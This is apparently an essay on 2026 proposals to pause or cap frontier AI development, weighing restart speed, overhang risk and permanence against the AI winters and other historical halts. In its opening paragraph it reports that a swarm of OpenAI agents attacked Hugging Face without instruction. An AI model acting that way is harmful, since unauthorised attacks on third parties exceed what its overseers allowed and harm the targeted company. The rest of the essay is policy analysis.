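In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He wanted outside evaluators to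 work inside each AI company, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026).

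Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, outlined a possible law that included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. He still opposed a full stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build AI safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

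The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day with its call for an immediate pause. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The group estimates from its modelling that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) takes a position between the two. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, thinks a large coalition of countries could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling chips and data centres, but he doubts that anyone could do it for decades. He would rather have limits that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way of approving the next step ("green-lighting"),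 than a single pause followed by an unchanged race.

Hardly anyone in this debate uses the AI winters as evidence. Carlsmith draws comparisons with aviation, medicines, nuclear power, biological weapons and the Second World War, and EconoTimes uses DNA research and the Boeing 737 Max. Daily Sabah's opinion piece *Trump’s tariffs and the prospects of a new ‘AI winter’* is one exception. It suggests that tariffs on Chinese technology could bring on another winter, which might serve as a "much-needed pause for reflection". But a funding collapse would leave no money to pay for that reflection. It is a little odd that the winters get so little attention, since they are the main halts AI research has had, but there are decent reasons for it.

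### Restarting on demand

The winters lend some support to the hopeful view that research restarts readily and that governments can therefore pause now and change their minds later. Once British ministers wanted a computing programme, they approved one within eighteen months of the Tokyo conference, and its managers had committed most of the money less than two years after that. A government ending a deliberate pause would already want to restart, so it would not have to wait for something like the alarm about Japan to prompt it.

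Biology offers a better precedent than either winter because fear stopped the research, as it would in an AI pause. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences announced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because some of the experiments might create biological hazards. Scientists obeyed the ban even though the Academy had no power to enforce it. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, strict guidelines replaced the ban, and the same scientists resumed the work about a year after they had stopped. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, adds that the authorities have since relaxed some of those guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than before the ban.

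But a year was short enough that biologists could fill it with other experiments in the same laboratories, and no student had to choose a career on the assumption that the field was closed. Heninger expects investors to return quickly after a ban but skilled people to return slowly, especially if the ban had looked likely to last more than a few years. Britain's experience in the 1980s supports this, since money returned first and companies then could not find enough staff who understood AI. A one-year pause therefore looks reversible, but a ten-year stop looks reversible only if somebody pays the researchers to stay together. Lifland's "many years" of slowdown falls uncomfortably between the two.

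The side that pauses also needs to restart before it loses its lead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale based on their scores on 38 tests. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another. A company at the front that stopped alone would therefore have lost its lead over the tenth-best model in little more than four months. These 2025 figures compare individual models, so they don't measure how far China is behind. But even the quickest recovery from a winter took years, far longer than four months.

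### The risk of a jump

Other critics fear that a pause would create an overhang, causing AI progress to resume too fast. Nora Belrose gave this as one argument against a pause in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Developers would skip models that safety researchers could otherwise have studied, and everyone else would have no time to adjust.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman says the feared burst of progress after a limit on AI requires two conditions. Somebody has to lift or evade the limit suddenly, and developers have to be able to catch up with roughly where they would have been without it.

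Heninger searched several hundred graphs of other technologies for such bursts, looking for a steady trend, then a halt with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest case was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. Drivers began putting them in cars in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, though it never quite returned to its old trend. The graph for optical cables fitted the shape better, but the pause had a technical cause rather than an outside one, because the next generation needed three changes at once.

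Heninger offers several explanations for this lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and staff gradually leave while it lasts. AI developers are also among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause would slow chip development too. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at "a similar or slower rate", if the ban ended at all.

This evidence is useful but weaker than several hundred graphs would suggest, because very few technologies have been halted by an outside cause. One reader responded to Heninger by citing the naval treaty that largely stopped battleship building between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving meanwhile, and the United States, which started the war with seven large aircraft carriers, built 27 in the 1940s. Heninger looked into it and found the figures for naval tonnage too unreliable to use. Another reader replied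 that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty, which seems right.

The winters are also ambiguous about whether AI would jump ahead after a pause. Strategic Computing gained little from faster computers, but neural networks improved suddenly around 2012. Unused progress can clearly build up in AI, but whether it leads to a sudden jump depends on other conditions.

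The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends, which governments partly control. Developers could use all the stored-up progress at once if a country walked out of an agreement and its rivals followed, but not if regulators raised a limit in steps, with tests at each one. A planned restart is therefore a good deal safer than a pause that breaks down, which would produce the worst jump.

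Timing also matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for slowing down most in "critical windows", the ranges of capability where efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. A pause just before such a window could do harm if developers then skipped past it. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 is that the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

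### A pause that nobody lifts

Some people expect a temporary ban to become permanent. The coalition that won it will still be there when it is due to expire, Heninger argues, while the industry that opposes it will have less money and influence. He mentions a study of policies that voters in American states had narrowly decided in referendums. About 40% were still in force a century later, in some cases after they had become less popular. (The same figure means that about 60% had gone, so "permanent" is a little strong.)

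British AI after 1973 shows that a halt can last without anyone renewing it. The research council's doubts were enough to keep AI small for about a decade, without a yearly vote, until people who wanted a computing programme for other reasons took up the cause. A pause that continues until somebody ends it has the same weakness. If a pause instead expires on a fixed date, its supporters have to make their case again to extend it.

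Several well-known people have warned against a lasting halt. Heninger's *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Altman, who said that we either make advanced AI go well "or we wait for the asteroid to hit". Belrose feared that enforcing a ban would require a world government, which would make permanent tyranny much more likely. Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. Heninger thinks these warnings are exaggerated.

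Carlsmith's more practical answer is that some research would probably continue in secret during a very long halt. He starts from an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Secret projects might progress more slowly because they would have fewer researchers and less equipment. But algorithms are much harder to inspect than data centres, and governments change. Carlsmith calls this a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades.

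Carlsmith also gives a rule for when to end a pause. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares more about humanity's future, or about 1 percentage point, for someone who cares more about people now alive. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet this threshold but later years might not, so he warns against requiring something like a formal proof of safety before anyone resumes. The rule depends on the accuracy of its estimates, and nobody can yet measure how much a year of research reduces the risk.

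### How a pause would differ from a winter

The last view is that the winters are too unlike a pause to be much use as evidence. Heninger left out halts in which progress had become harder for technical reasons, because they reveal little about the effects of policy. That standard would exclude most of the second winter, because regulators had no part in it. Congress's restrictions on military research would qualify, but they hardly stopped the largest university groups.

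The differences between the winters and a deliberate pause are a good reason not to copy recovery times from the winters. They are a weaker reason to ignore the winters altogether, because the main differences are known and we can at least say whether each would speed up or slow down recovery.

After a winter, funders had to regain their belief that AI worked. A deliberate pause would stem from fear of AI's success, so nobody would need persuading that it works, which should make a restart much faster. However, the officials who lift a pause will have to say what has changed, whereas officials in 1983 could fund AI without first showing that it was safe. New training data is also getting harder to find and data centres are getting harder to build, so a safety pause could be what EconoTimes calls "a convenient public reason for a plateau". In that case, the pause would conceal a winter, and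 money might be slow to return.

Commercial demand for AI is stronger now than it was in 1988, when few companies still wanted to buy expert systems. Karpf notes that in 2026 Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion and had made a profit two quarters in a row. Such demand strongly favours a fast restart, especially if companies are allowed to keep selling their existing models during the pause, because the income lets them keep their staff. A long pause, however, would do more harm to chip development than the winters did. Both winters barely affected chipmakers because they had many other customers. They now depend on AI companies, so a collapse in orders would leave chips slower at the restart than they would otherwise have been.

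Some research continued through the AI winters despite funding cuts. IBM kept working on speech recognition after DARPA stopped paying for it, and neural network research survived in psychology and engineering departments. A law that banned all frontier research would leave researchers nowhere to continue, so skills would decay faster and the restart would be slower. But a narrow limit hardly interrupts research. Lifland's group estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Allowing safety research during a pause would also help preserve skills. Carlsmith wants it to continue on real AI systems throughout, and the people doing it would keep many of the skills they need to build models.

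British researchers could read American papers throughout the 1970s, but today the most valuable methods stay inside a few companies. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a company like this broke up during a pause, outsiders could not rebuild its work from published papers.

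Secrecy would also delay permission to restart. Carlsmith points out that an international body approving each new step may need to see a country's most sensitive methods to judge whether they are safe, and that American officials would assume any Chinese staff were passing those methods on. He thinks domestic regulators could handle this much better, because a national agency can hold companies' secrets without competing with them.

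Very little of what Freddy's builders knew survived in the robot, but a finished AI model is a file of weights. Its owner can copy it, store it for years and run it again as soon as a pause ends, provided that somebody has also kept the software and suitable chips. This makes a fast restart more likely. It also makes a pause harder to maintain, because copies already released to the public will keep working. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats that loss as a reason to think about restraint before it is needed.

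The largest difference between the winters and a pause today may be that AI systems already do part of the work of developing their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The recovery of the 1980s stalled for lack of skilled people, who took years to train, whereas a company can start thousands of copies of a model in an afternoon. But people still led about three-quarters of Anthropic's research in August, and they could resign during a pause. Regulators might also bar AI systems from doing AI research until long after everything else has restarted.

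After a pause of a year or two, companies that kept their staff could probably return to full speed within months. The AI winters become more relevant the longer and more complete the pause is. After ten years without frontier research, stored model weights would still run, but many of the people who knew how to make better ones would have moved to other work.

### A two-year cap in numbers

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth as much computing to reach the same performance twelve months later. At that rate, efficiency would grow about 36-fold (6 × 6) over two ordinary years.

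Now suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years. Researchers can still think, write code and run small experiments, but they make progress at only a quarter of the usual exponential rate. The gain over two years is then 6^(2 × ¼) = √6, or about 2.4 times.

Hardware improves as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 1.7 over two years. A developer with an unchanged budget could therefore resume with a training run worth about 4.1 of the old ones (2.4 × 1.7).

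The quarter is a guess, so the table varies it. It also gives results for a slower rate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, the figure in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The last column converts the sixfold results into months of ordinary progress.

| Share of normal algorithmic progress that continues | Algorithms alone, at sixfold a year | With hardware, at sixfold a year | With hardware, at threefold a year | Months of ordinary progress stored up (sixfold) |
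|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| A quarter | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Half | 6 | 10 | 5.1 | 14 |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 25 | 8.8 | 19 |
| All | 36 | 61 | 15 | 24 |

In the quarter case, developers get about eight months of progress at once when the cap ends. That is a substantial jump, perhaps the gap between a model and the one two releases later. But the cap lasted 24 months, so it still delayed AI by about 16. The rate of algorithmic progress has little effect on these figures, much less than the share of that progress that continues under the cap. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the stored progress comes to about nine months instead of eight, because ordinary progress is slower too.

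If the company lost people and needed six months to rebuild its training team before it could use any of the stored progress, the total delay would rise from about 16 months to 22. If the fall in orders stopped chips from improving altogether, the jump would shrink from 4.1 times to 2.4, or about five months' worth.

Hardware plays a small part in this, unlike in the winters. Computing became at least a thousand times cheaper during the second winter, on its longer dating. At 1.3 times a year, the same improvement would take about 26 years. A modern overhang would consist mostly of ideas, which accumulate only if people keep working. Algorithms mattered in the last decade too, but less. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times a year. That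 is well below today's estimates, although those estimates cover different kinds of model.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether a cap would slow algorithmic progress to a quarter of its normal pace. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. This suggests that algorithmic progress under a cap could continue at well above a quarter of its normal pace, in which case the cap would cause much less delay than its supporters hoped. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a cap covered experiments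 as well as final training runs, it could slow the search for better algorithms considerably.

The figure alarmed some supporters of international limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that many proposed agreements depend on watching large computing clusters, and that small, unwatched ones might now be enough to build something dangerous. Another user replied that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. That is a fair correction, but the problem is only delayed, since next year's algorithms will need less.

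A cap might also hide some progress until it ends, because many new methods help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one method saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If researchers had found such a method under a strict cap and counted it at 1.1, the gain of 4.1 in the quarter case would really be about 15, or 16 months of ordinary progress. They wouldn't know this until they trained a large model. Some other methods would work less well than expected at full size, and engineers would need time to find out which. Both problems are smaller if the cap is close to the size of today's largest runs, because researchers can then test ideas at nearly full scale.

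Limits on results would avoid part of the difficulty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set limits using pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, together with other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms, so ideas stored up during a pause would count against the limit as soon as work resumed. But pre-training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could keep improving its reinforcement learning while its loss stayed the same.
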